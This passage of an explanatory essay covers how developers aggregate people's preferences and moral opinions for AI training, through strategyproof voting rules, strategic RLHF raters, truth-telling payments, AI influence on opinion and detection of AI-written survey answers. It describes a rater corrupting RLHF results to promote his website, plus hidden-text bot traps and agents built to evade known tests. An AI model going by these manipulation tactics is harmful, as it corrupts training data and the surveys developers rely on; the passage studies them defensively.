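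The others can do the same. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the reports become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is 5 again because these views happen to be evenly balanced. But anyone who reads the answers will think that parents are far apart, when most are close to the middle. The CoVal scores also use average ratings, so they are open to the same tactic.

The median, the middle answer when all are sorted, removes the incentive. It is 5 whether the last parent reports 8 or 10. He could move it only by reporting below 5, which would move it away from what he wants. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, and the median is strategyproof as long as everyone prefers results nearer to their own view. A parent who would accept a clear yes or a clear no, but hates vague answers, doesn't fit that condition.

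Now suppose that nobody lies, but an AI has persuaded the middle three parents to move up by 2. The views are then 2, 6, 7, 8 and 8. The median rises from 5 to 7, while the mean rises only to 6.2. So a rule that resists lying can still be vulnerable to influence. The median is safer than the mean against lying, but here it is more exposed to influence because it ignores how extreme the outer answers are and depends heavily on whoever is in the middle.

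### Why no voting rule is safe in general

Many choices can't be placed on a scale from 0 to 10. For these, Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick a winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's first choice always wins.

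Raters can steer a model trained with RLHF by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result by Siththaranjan and others that when raters disagree for reasons the model can't see, RLHF implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose five raters rank three possible answers: condemn secret reading, set out both sides, or offer to install the copying software. Three rank them in that order, and two put both sides first, then condemnation, then the software. Condemnation wins with 8 points, against 7 for both sides and 0 for the software. But if the two raters falsely rank condemnation last, it drops to 6 points and both sides wins with 7. The developer's data would also wrongly show that those two raters prefer the software to condemnation.

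The theorem doesn't show how often people will do this. In the experiment in *Information and strategic voting*, participants chose among three options. When they didn't know what the others wanted and their second choice was worth little to them, they voted for it 5 per cent of the time. That rose to 17 per cent when they knew the others' preferences, and to almost 25 per cent when the second choice was also worth more. Most people still voted honestly, but information about other voters made strategic voting more common. An assistant that can estimate how other parents will answer could give everyone that information.

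Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and so is taking the median if the preferences people may have are suitably restricted. A developer can also use chance, for example by picking one participant at random and doing what she asks, which is called random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategyproof ways to combine preferences for AI alignment and uses random dictatorship as its main example. Nobody gains by lying, since a participant's answer matters only if she is picked, and then it decides the result. But the procedure discards nearly all the evidence that people's opinions provide. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, so is the procedure, however many people take part.

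### Strategic raters in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much damage strategic raters can do and how much a developer must give up to stop them. In their setup, each rater scores an answer by giving each of its features a weight and adding up the results. She compares pairs of answers and usually chooses the one she scores higher. A strategic rater chooses as though she had different weights. The developer estimates everyone's weights from their choices and looks for the policy (the model's way of answering) with the highest average score.

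One of their examples has two raters. The first cares only about protecting the child and the second only about preserving trust. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on protection and 0 on trust. If both raters report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike trust as much as the second values it, their weights on trust cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

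A single rater can do far more harm than this. Suppose 100 raters each give accuracy a weight of 0.01, and another rater cares only that the assistant mentions his parenting website. Answer A is as accurate as possible. Answer B is extremely formal and useless except for a passing mention of the website, which is worth 0.01 to him. Nobody cares about formality, but he claims to give it a weight of 1, so B narrowly wins even though its true value to the group is about a hundredth of A's. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in this way.

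In that example, one man can claim a preference as strong as those of the other hundred combined. A developer could prevent this by scaling everyone's weights to the same total, but the paper's next result holds even then. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof turns a strategyproof RLHF method into a strategyproof voting rule, to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. For methods that use chance, the proof relies on a later theorem of Gibbard's, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

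To see where 1/k comes from, suppose each of 1,000 parents has written a favourite wording for the assistant's answer, worth 1 to its author and almost nothing to anyone else. They all rank the same compromise second, at 0.99. A random dictatorship picks one parent's favourite, for a total value of about 1, when the compromise would have given 990. Any rule that chose the compromise because everyone rates it highly would give parents a reason to hide how much they like it. The paper's abstract says strategyproof methods perform k times worse than the best policy, but this is a limit on what such a method can guarantee, and the loss could be small on questions where most people share a first choice.

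Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that does better under added assumptions, which they call the pessimistic median. It has four steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced her choices.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

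If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. But the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates leave a small incentive to lie. The upper bound on a rater's gain from lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The upper bound on lost welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. To double the number of raters without enlarging the second part, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater.

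The assumptions are restrictive. The developer must know in advance which features people care about, and each person's score must be a simple weighted sum of them. A father who thinks privacy matters more as his daughter gets older fits only if one of the features combines privacy with age. The model must also be able to set each feature at any level without affecting the others. The developer could then maximize both protection and trust, but people argue about secret reading because it gives up trust for protection.

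The method works because each feature can be set independently. When features don't compete, the best policy sets each one to its maximum or minimum, so raters are voting between two options and gain nothing by misreporting. But such a vote ignores how much people care. The proof that the method approaches the best policy assumes that the median weight gets close to the average as the number of raters grows, which fails if a minority feels strongly. Suppose 900 families give the copying software a weight of 1 and 100 refugee families, whose relatives a leak would endanger, give it −20. The average is −1.1, so the software does more harm than good, but the median is 1 and the method would recommend it.

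Other researchers accept weaker protection. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, though it is not strategyproof. The paper assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. Under that assumption, no group gains by lying about its favourite, but groups may still lie about the rest of their ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than averages, models that represent different groups separately, and richer questions than "which of these two do you prefer?" Organised attacks on feedback data are a related problem that researchers usually study separately, by assuming that some share of the data is corrupt and asking how much the result can change.

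### People who only want the right answer

All these raters wanted different results, but people whose opinions serve as evidence can have a reason to misreport even when they all want the correct answer. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that it can be irrational for all of them to vote as their own information suggests.

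Suppose the developer will adopt a principle only if all 12 members of a panel support it. Each member judges independently and is right 70 per cent of the time. One member has doubts. Her vote makes a difference only if the other 11 all vote yes, so she considers what she should believe in that case. If they are voting honestly, there are 11 judgments in favour and one, her own, against. One of the 11 cancels hers, and the remaining ten multiply the odds that the principle is right by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. She should therefore vote yes despite her doubts. If every doubter reasons like this, the panel can be unanimous even when half its members privately disagree.

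Once the others start hiding their doubts, their votes are weaker evidence and she has less reason to hide hers. In the stable outcome, doubters vote yes some of the time. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) found that a unanimity rule can then make both kinds of mistake likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants did vote to convict under unanimity when their own information pointed to innocence, although the theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted group verdicts.

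Several points make the problem look manageable. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that honest voting can be rational if jurors can have limited discussion beforehand, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) argued that whenever honest voting would make a group with a common aim reliable, some pattern of strategic voting would too. A developer can also avoid threshold voting by collecting each person's judgment and combining the odds itself. Someone who shares the developer's aim and trusts its arithmetic then has nothing to correct by misreporting.

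A shared AI adviser makes it harder to say which judgment people should report. Suppose 101 people each have a first impression that is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. They then all see an AI's answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The AI is more reliable than any one of them, so each should believe its answer over her own first impression. If all 101 honestly report what they now believe, they all give the AI's answer and are right 70 per cent of the time. If they report their first impressions instead, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. The group would do best if about two members voted with the AI and the rest voted on first impressions, because the AI's answer is about as strong as two first impressions (its odds of being right, 0.7 ÷ 0.3, are close to the square of one person's odds, 0.6 ÷ 0.4). People can't be expected to arrange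 that themselves, but a developer can ask for first impressions and add the AI's answer once.

People who care about the truth may also exaggerate because they are sure they are right. Suppose a mother thinks secret reading deserves a 7, but believes that the assistant has misled most other parents into saying 4. She may report 10 to correct for this. Her exaggeration brings the average closer to the truth if she is right about the others, but if she is wrong, the developer has counted her overconfidence as evidence. The developer could limit the damage by using the median, but would then ignore her even if she were the only one who knew better. It would help more to ask her separately what she thinks, how sure she is and what she believes has misled the others, since the developer can check that last claim.

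### Paying people for honest answers

Developers could also pay people to report their views honestly. Economists have designed payments for cases where nobody knows the correct answers. These payments depend only on how each person's answers compare with other participants' answers.

The first is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It pays each person according to how well her answer predicts the answer of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer answers honestly, her judgment is evidence about the peer's answer, so she expects to earn most by reporting it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that the payment works only if one person's private judgment is informative about another's, and that honesty is only one of several stable patterns, including some in which everybody gives uninformative answers and can earn just as much.

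Paying people only for agreement would reward them for always giving the popular answer. A later version, called correlated agreement, therefore pays two people when their answers to the same question match and subtracts a penalty based on how often their answers to different questions match. A person who always answers "wrong" loses as much from the penalty as she gains from the payment.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people for two things: their own answer and their estimate of how others will answer. Each answer's score is

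log (share of people who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40 per cent of parents admit that they find secret reading acceptable, and the average prediction was 30 per cent. That answer scores log(40/30), or about 0.29, while the opposite answer scores log(60/70), or about −0.15.

Rewarding answers that prove more common than predicted encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. A parent who approves of secret reading usually thinks it is more widely accepted than a parent who disapproves does. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share her view, which would make her true answer more common than predicted. A parent who disapproves expects the same of his own answer, and either parent can expect this even when in the minority.

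In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested whether paying people for high truth-serum scores makes their answers more honest. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which did not exist. Participants who knew that the top-scoring third of them would each earn $25 claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people paid at random, but about as many real ones. This held even when they could earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. In a later study, the serum also worked better than a solemn oath to tell the truth. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which claims of recognition had to be false, and they can't check moral opinions that way.

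The assumptions behind these payments are also harder to meet on moral questions. The truth serum assumes a large sample of people who start with the same expectations about the public. According to *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), peer prediction can work when people start with different beliefs, but only approximately and with a large, representative pool. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines people who hold a view to some degree but must answer yes or no. Those close to the dividing line may gain by giving the other answer, and on a hard moral question many people could be close to it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) takes another approach, which aims to give truthful raters more influence or payment over many rounds. On moral questions, it is unclear how a developer could identify truthful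 raters, and if it judged truthfulness by agreement with its own model, the circularity would return.

### When everyone can consult the same AI

Raters who can all consult the same AI can agree by copying its answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, show why this defeats ordinary peer prediction and propose rewarding two raters only for agreeing more often on the same question than on different questions, among questions to which the AI gave the same answer. Raters who merely copy the AI agree equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing.

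The table shows the average payment in an example where "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and the AI and each independent rater are right 80 per cent of the time. Two independent raters agree on the same question 68 per cent of the time (both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent). They agree on different questions 50 per cent of the time, so the ordinary payment is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

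| The two raters | Ordinary payment | Payment after allowing for the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge alone | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Both copy the AI | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies the AI, the other judges alone | 0.18 | 0 |
| One corrects half the AI's mistakes, the other judges alone | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Under the ordinary payment, two people who copy the AI earn nearly three times as much as two who think for themselves. Even a lone copier earns as much as an honest rater for less work, and would earn more if the AI were more accurate than people. The risk also exists in practice. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, where people chose between AI-written answers, GPT-4's choices were more informative about human raters' choices than one expert's choices were about another's.

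The repaired payment gives nothing to people who copy the AI, but it still rewards the person who catches some of the AI's mistakes. That fits Goldman's view that agreement counts only if the person would have been less likely to agree with bad advice.

Zhang and colleagues tested the repair by replacing some of the workers in real data with simulated cheaters. On the data about AI-written answers, the repaired method ranked a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary method. In its worst tenth of trials, the ordinary method did so at most 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. But their strongest guarantee requires the developer's sample of AI answers to account for all the agreement among copiers, and in their tests it generally didn't, even when the sample came from the model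 the copiers used. A weaker condition usually held if the developer used the right model. It protects against people who copy or answer at random, but not against people who think about a question and then deliberately blend their judgment with the AI's. The five models tested are also old, and the researchers warn that the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI became much better than people at the task.

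A more basic problem is that the method was designed to catch cheating. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person's own judgment and the AI's answer are related only because both track the truth. A parent whom the assistant persuaded months ago breaks that assumption without cheating. If she reports her sincere opinion, she earns nothing because it matches the AI's answer. If she still remembers her independent first impression, she would earn more by reporting that, even though she no longer believes it. This may suit a developer that wants evidence, since her first impression is more useful than another copy of the AI's view. But it is a bad way to find out what she wants now, and a developer that discarded low-scoring raters would exclude people for changing their minds.

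The Bayesian truth serum has a different problem. Suppose the assistant tells everyone that 70 per cent of parents condemn secret reading, and they all believe it. Their own opinions no longer affect their predictions, so nobody expects her true answer to be surprisingly common, and the scoring gives no reason to be honest. Or suppose half of all parents would condemn secret reading without AI, and everyone predicts 50 per cent, but the assistant quietly raises the real figure to 60. Condemning it then scores log(60/50), or about 0.18, and the opposite answer scores about −0.22. Until people realise how much the assistant has changed opinion, they score higher by following it.

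Paying people to report their real views, even if it worked perfectly, would not change where those views came from. If people believe something because the assistant told them, the developer is paying them to repeat its own model's opinion.

### How one person's misreport spreads

A misreport can also shift other people's sincere opinions. In the example of the five parents with views of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, a developer who uses the mean would give the model a position of 5. If the parent at 8 reports 10, the next model takes a position of 5.4 instead. If all five parents then consult it and move a quarter of the way towards its position, the average of their true views rises from 5 to 5.1. If he reports honestly from then on, the average stays at 5.1, provided that nothing else changes their minds.

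If he adds 2 in every survey, the average true view rises by 0.1 each time. After ten surveys it is 6, and the five parents' views all lie between about 5.8 and 6.2, because they have been moving towards the same model. Switching to the median then would not help, since the median of their true views is also about 6. If the developer had used the median from the start, his lie would never have affected the model. Real parents would have their own reasons to move back towards their original views, so the drift would probably be slower and eventually stop.

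No experiment in this section's sources follows a deliberate lie through a whole feedback loop. There is better evidence that a biased model can influence sincere users. In one version of the experiment on sad and happy faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, the researchers told people that their AI partner was another person. Their share of "more sad" answers still rose, from 50.5 per cent in the first block to 55.3 per cent in the last. So a bias that enters a model may spread to people who don't know they are interacting with AI.

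A developer that discovers the lie after ten rounds would have to go back to the first survey, remove the man's exaggeration and retrain from the answers people gave before any model had passed it on to them. Deleting only his latest answer wouldn't repair the damage, because the other four parents are telling the truth and their views still average about 6.

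## Collecting opinions so that AI influence can be estimated

A developer can go back to the opinions people held before a model influenced them only if the developer recorded those opinions at the time. A survey in which each person answers once, with no questions about AI, leaves no such record. The developer can improve on this by following six steps.

### The procedure

1. State the purpose. Before recruiting anyone, the developer writes down whether it will treat the opinions as moral evidence or as expressions of people's interests. This choice determines whom it should ask and whether it should discount copied views. Publishing this decision stops the developer from calling the results evidence when it likes them and mere preferences when it doesn't.
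2. Record AI use. The developer asks how often each person uses an assistant, which one, and whether they have ever asked it about this question. It is best to ask some days before the main survey. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn that drawing attention to AI during a study can make participants suspicious or change how they behave. The answers will be incomplete anyway. Participants in *A moral Turing test* often struggled to tell AI-written moral justifications from human ones, so a mother may have read a chatbot's argument in a parenting newsletter without knowing it.
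3. Ask for a view and its reasons before offering any help. Each person answers yes or no, says how sure she is and gives her main reason in her own words. If the opinions serve as evidence, this is the answer least affected by what comes next. If they express interests, it is a record of what she wanted at the start.
4. Randomise the help. Some participants discuss the question with an AI that argues yes, some with an AI that argues no, and some with no AI. The developer should first check that each AI argues as intended, as Lyu and colleagues did in a separate validation study. It could add a fourth group that uses its ordinary assistant, whose influence it most needs to know about.
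5. Follow up later. The same people answer again some weeks afterwards without AI, including on questions the AI never discussed. Tossell and colleagues concluded from their cadets' changes of mind that isolated recommendations are unlikely to change moral priorities for good. The developer should also compare how many people drop out of each group. If those who disliked arguing with the AI leave, the rest will look more persuaded than the group really was.
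6. Report raw and adjusted results together, with the assumptions behind the adjustment. A reader who rejects the assumptions can still use the raw figures.

### An example with three groups

Suppose a developer randomly divides 3,000 parents into three groups of 1,000, then asks them whether secret reading is wrong. Among parents whose AI argued that it is, 66 per cent say yes. Among those whose AI argued that it isn't, 46 per cent say yes. Among those who had no AI, 58 per cent say yes.

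The AI's side therefore made a difference of 20 points. Chance differences between the groups could affect this figure, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 1,000)

which is about 4 points. The table gives the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued yes, against AI argued no | 20 points | 4.3 |
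| AI argued yes, against no AI | 8 points | 4.2 |
| No AI, against AI argued no | 12 points | 4.3 |

The AI that argued no moved people 12 points, and the other moved them 8. The margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 7.5 points, so the developer can't conclude that either side is easier to argue.

The 20-point gap is also not an exact measure of how many people's answers depended on which AI they got. The share is 20 per cent if nobody reacts against an AI by moving away from its side, but higher if some people do, because their changes cancel out other people's.

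The first answers from step 3 make the estimate more precise because the developer can subtract much of the variation that existed before the conversations. If the first and later answers correlate at 0.7, the margin on the 20-point gap shrinks from 4.3 to about 3 points. With three groups and no first answers, the developer would need roughly twice as many people for the same precision.

Suppose the developer's ordinary public survey finds that 60 per cent of parents say yes. According to its records, a quarter of the parents surveyed had asked its assistant, which argues yes. If those conversations had the same effect as the ones in the experiment, they raised the yes share by a quarter of 8 points, or 2 points. The developer should report 60 per cent raw and about 58 per cent adjusted. The experiment's margin of error alone would allow an adjustment of 1 to 3 points. The developer should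 say that this range leaves out the biggest uncertainty, which is whether parents with a real decision to make respond as participants did.

### Earlier exposure

The experiment estimates the short-term effect of one conversation. The follow-up shows whether that effect fades, but not what happens to someone who consults an assistant every week for years. The effects of repeated advice might add up, or people might get used to it and stop reacting.

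The 58 per cent isn't the share of parents who would say yes in a world without AI, either. Suppose that before chat assistants existed, only 50 per cent would have said yes, and that several years of AI advice have since raised that figure by 8 points in all three groups. The experiment would produce the same results, so it couldn't detect the earlier shift.

Parents who have never used an assistant may have been affected too. Rilla and colleagues use the term "LLM spillover" for changes in behaviour that come from people's experience or expectations of language models, even when no model is involved in the task. They point to evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release, and that brief exposure to a model reduced the variety of people's ideas when they later worked unaided. This evidence concerns words and ideas more than moral views, but a parent who uses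 an assistant can easily repeat its moral arguments to a spouse who doesn't.

Earlier exposure also makes a small gap hard to interpret. If the AI that argues yes barely changes people's opinions, they may be resistant to it, or everyone it could persuade may have already heard the argument from an assistant at home. The AI use recorded in step 2 helps distinguish these explanations. If people who have never asked an assistant about the question change their opinions much more than those who have, the second explanation becomes more likely, though the two kinds of people may differ in other ways.

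### Answers that an AI wrote

Some members of the group without AI may also secretly use AI to answer. A mother whom an assistant persuaded last year still holds the opinion she reports, but if a program filled in the questionnaire, perhaps nobody holds that opinion. Suppose that a tenth of the answers in the group without AI came from programs that always said yes. About 53 per cent of the real people in that group would then be in favour, not 58. If the other two groups contained no such programs, the AI that argued yes would have moved people about 13 points and the other AI only 7, so the AI that argued yes would have had the larger effect, not the smaller one as it first appeared.

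In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported building a program that completed surveys with coherent, plausible answers. He argued that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that he and others had conflated three things: people who get AI help with some answers, programs that fill in a survey when someone gives them a link, and programs that operate undetected in a managed panel with no human involved. The last would need to build a believable account history and pass checks on devices and behaviour, and Rothschild and colleagues say Westwood never tested whether a program could. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. They published the reply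 themselves after a journal rejected it.

Estimates of how common AI-written answers are vary with what researchers count and where they recruit.

- In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who had AI help with at least one written answer. They suspected people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted text for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. In their basic five-minute survey, this flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.
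- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked mainly for programs that complete whole surveys. Between 6 per cent (Prolific) and 41 per cent (Mechanical Turk) of respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of five tests.
- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study funded by Prolific and led by one of its employees, Andrew Gordon. It flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could check the detection tool.

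All three studies found Mechanical Turk much worse than the alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues note that it stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026. They also gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 per cent failed. The 6 per cent failure rate on Prolific was not significantly higher. Without the in-person comparison, a reader might have attributed all the failures on Prolific to AI.

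A consultation open to anyone through a public link runs a bigger risk of AI-written responses than one that uses a managed panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. On review, they suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

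### How well researchers can detect them

AI use is hard to detect from the text alone when the AI has polished a person's own answer or imitated a particular respondent. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) mixed AI-generated answers with real ones from three surveys that predate 2020, so the real ones must have been written by people. They measured each detector by the probability that it rates a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When an AI wrote answers from the questions alone, the best detectors scored between about 0.8 and 0.93. When an AI only polished a person's own answer, the better ones scored 0.6 to 0.75. When an AI imitated a particular respondent through the entire survey, most scored close to 0.5.

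Their own method uses four signs from the whole questionnaire: the length of a respondent's shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely each answer sticks to its question, and how many questions the respondent answered. People skip optional questions and give two-word answers more than the AI did. In one survey, the AI imitators typically filled in ten written fields, and real people filled in two. The method compares each respondent with as few as five answers known to be human and scores the respondent on the most suspicious of the four signs. This raised the average score for imitators from 0.61 to 0.75.

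The method still makes many mistakes. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of people, it caught 27.7 per cent of the imitators. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were AI imitators, it would flag about 28 of them and 45 real people, so most of the deleted answers would be genuine.

Watching how someone fills in the survey works better. Zhang and colleagues kept five tests. One checks for unnatural typing, one tests for knowledge that an AI has but almost no human does, two hide different kinds of instruction in transparent text that only a program will read, and one is a standard bot check. Every commercial AI agent with simple instructions failed at least one test, and so did the agents that six independent experts built without seeing the survey. But an agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught.

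Zhang and colleagues find that last result less worrying than it sounds, because the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while a participant earned $1. Nobody would use it to make money, but someone might use it to change how an AI system behaves. A thousand false answers would cost about $6,200 and require a thousand believable accounts, which a company or a campaign could manage. A developer should therefore keep its tests secret and vary them, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and should expect cheats to try harder if the survey has real consequences.

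Asking people whether they used AI is less reliable than either method. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups admitted using it, even those whose copying and pasting revealed it. They found no suspected use among 50 people they asked not to use AI, but they had flagged only about four of 50 in the basic version, so the request may have made no difference. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29.4 per cent of respondents gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) reports that automated detectors have limits and that someone still needs to read the answers.

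### What happens when researchers delete suspect answers

AI-written answers can change a survey's moral conclusions. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, and those who passed rated it 1.04. As a result, the average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk participants, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect answers, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

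The filter may have removed real opinions on that question, even though the repair looks successful. A person who uses AI to fill in surveys presumably thinks it acceptable, and may well be sincere. If some of those who failed were people rather than programs, deleting them disproportionately removed people with that view.

Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study also differed from other participants on six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones and privacy. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in a bedroom. AI may not have caused these differences, because many suspected users were probably clicking through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them. Only 67 per cent of suspected users passed a simple reading check that current chatbots answer correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others.

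Not all AI help discredits an answer. A father who isn't fluent in English may use an assistant to translate his own view. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes help that affects only how an answer reads from help that shapes the answer itself. Paste detection flags both. A developer that deletes everyone who pasted text may remove immigrant families from a count of people's interests, which is worse than keeping some answers that AI has reworded. The developer should report results with and without the suspect answers, and interview a random part of the sample in person or by live video. Rilla and colleagues consider supervised sessions the most reliable check, although they take far more staff time and raise privacy concerns. If the supervised answers match the online ones, the suspect answers probably haven't distorted the results much.

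### Four other safeguards

Some safeguards try to reach opinions that AI hasn't influenced, or to keep influenced ones from doing damage. Each fails in its own way.

| Safeguard | What it offers | How it fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions from before widespread AI use | Answers that no chat assistant affected | They age, and carry older errors | Comparing how an opinion has changed |
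| Panels of people who don't use AI | Current answers with less AI influence | Members are unusual, and hear AI arguments from other people | Comparing with similar AI users |
| Several unlike advisers | Mistakes that might not all point the same way | They may share training data | Testing whether an answer depends on the adviser |
| Keeping influenced answers out of training | Breaks the loop at the point where a model learns | Influenced answers are hard to identify | Training on first answers instead |

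Of these, only old surveys are certain to be free of influence from chat assistants, which is why Wang and colleagues used them as their human standard. But a survey from 2019 can't measure what parents think about software that didn't exist then, and people in 2019 had their own bad sources. If 50 per cent of parents condemned secret reading in 2019 and 58 per cent do now, the increase might come from assistants, from news stories or from a new generation of parents. Old opinions aren't fully independent of AI either. A model trained on what people wrote in 2019 may generate answers condemning secret reading because those people condemned it, so treating its agreement with the survey as further evidence would again count the same opinions twice.

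People who avoid AI are becoming a less representative sample. In Tamura's study, experience with language models was far rarer among the older adults, so a panel of non-users would have too few young parents. The developer can give the young parents more weight, but this won't help if those few avoid AI because they distrust technology, which may also affect their opinion of monitoring software. The developer could instead pay a random selection of ordinary users to stop using assistants for three months. Comparing them with users who carried on would show the effect of three months' use, although they would still remember what they had learned before.

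Using several AI assistants helps only if they can disagree. Assistants from three companies may have learned from much of the same text and from similar raters, and they already give advice in a similar style. Before relying on them, a developer should ask all three the question many times. If they all condemn secret reading, agreement among their users adds little evidence that it is wrong. The developer could also compare the assistants' mistakes on factual questions about families with known answers. Assistants that make the same factual mistakes probably also overlook some of the same moral considerations. The assistants in the three-group experiment avoid this difficulty because the developer instructs them to disagree, though they may still leave out the same considerations.

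Keeping influenced answers out of the training data would avoid the mistake Qiu and colleagues describe, of treating preference data as though the model had not affected it. But it is hard to tell which answers to remove. Suppose 600 of 1,000 parents condemn secret reading, as the assistant does, and the developer discards 200 of those answers because the parents had asked the assistant about it. If 150 of the 200 already condemned it before they asked, the developer has discarded opinions they had formed themselves. Without AI, parents would have split 550 to 450, but the remaining answers are tied at 400 each. The developer would also be excluding the people who use its product most. Training on everyone's answers from step 3 avoids both problems, at least for influence that began after the survey started.

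### How past consultations handled influence

*Collective Constitutional AI* reports a public consultation held in 2023, too early for most participants to have had much moral advice from a chatbot. It is useful mainly as a model for later exercises. The researchers recruited 1,002 Americans to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. They expected the screen to introduce little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two fifths had not, and many of them might have failed the screen. A similar screen today would remove the few people who could serve as a comparison group.

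The consultation also exposed the public to some of the company's own ideas, since it began with 21 example statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it meant that people read many other views before writing their own. The researchers thought the examples were unlikely to have changed the outcome, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the examples. That is a fair point about the votes, but examples can also affect what later participants think of suggesting. A developer could ask each person for a statement at the start, hold it back until that person has voted, and then report how many of the winning principles began as the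 developer's own examples.

To choose statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the probability of agreement in one group by that in the other. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72 and just misses. This method keeps one group from outvoting the other. However, a view that both groups took from the same assistant would pass easily and look like common ground between people who otherwise disagree.

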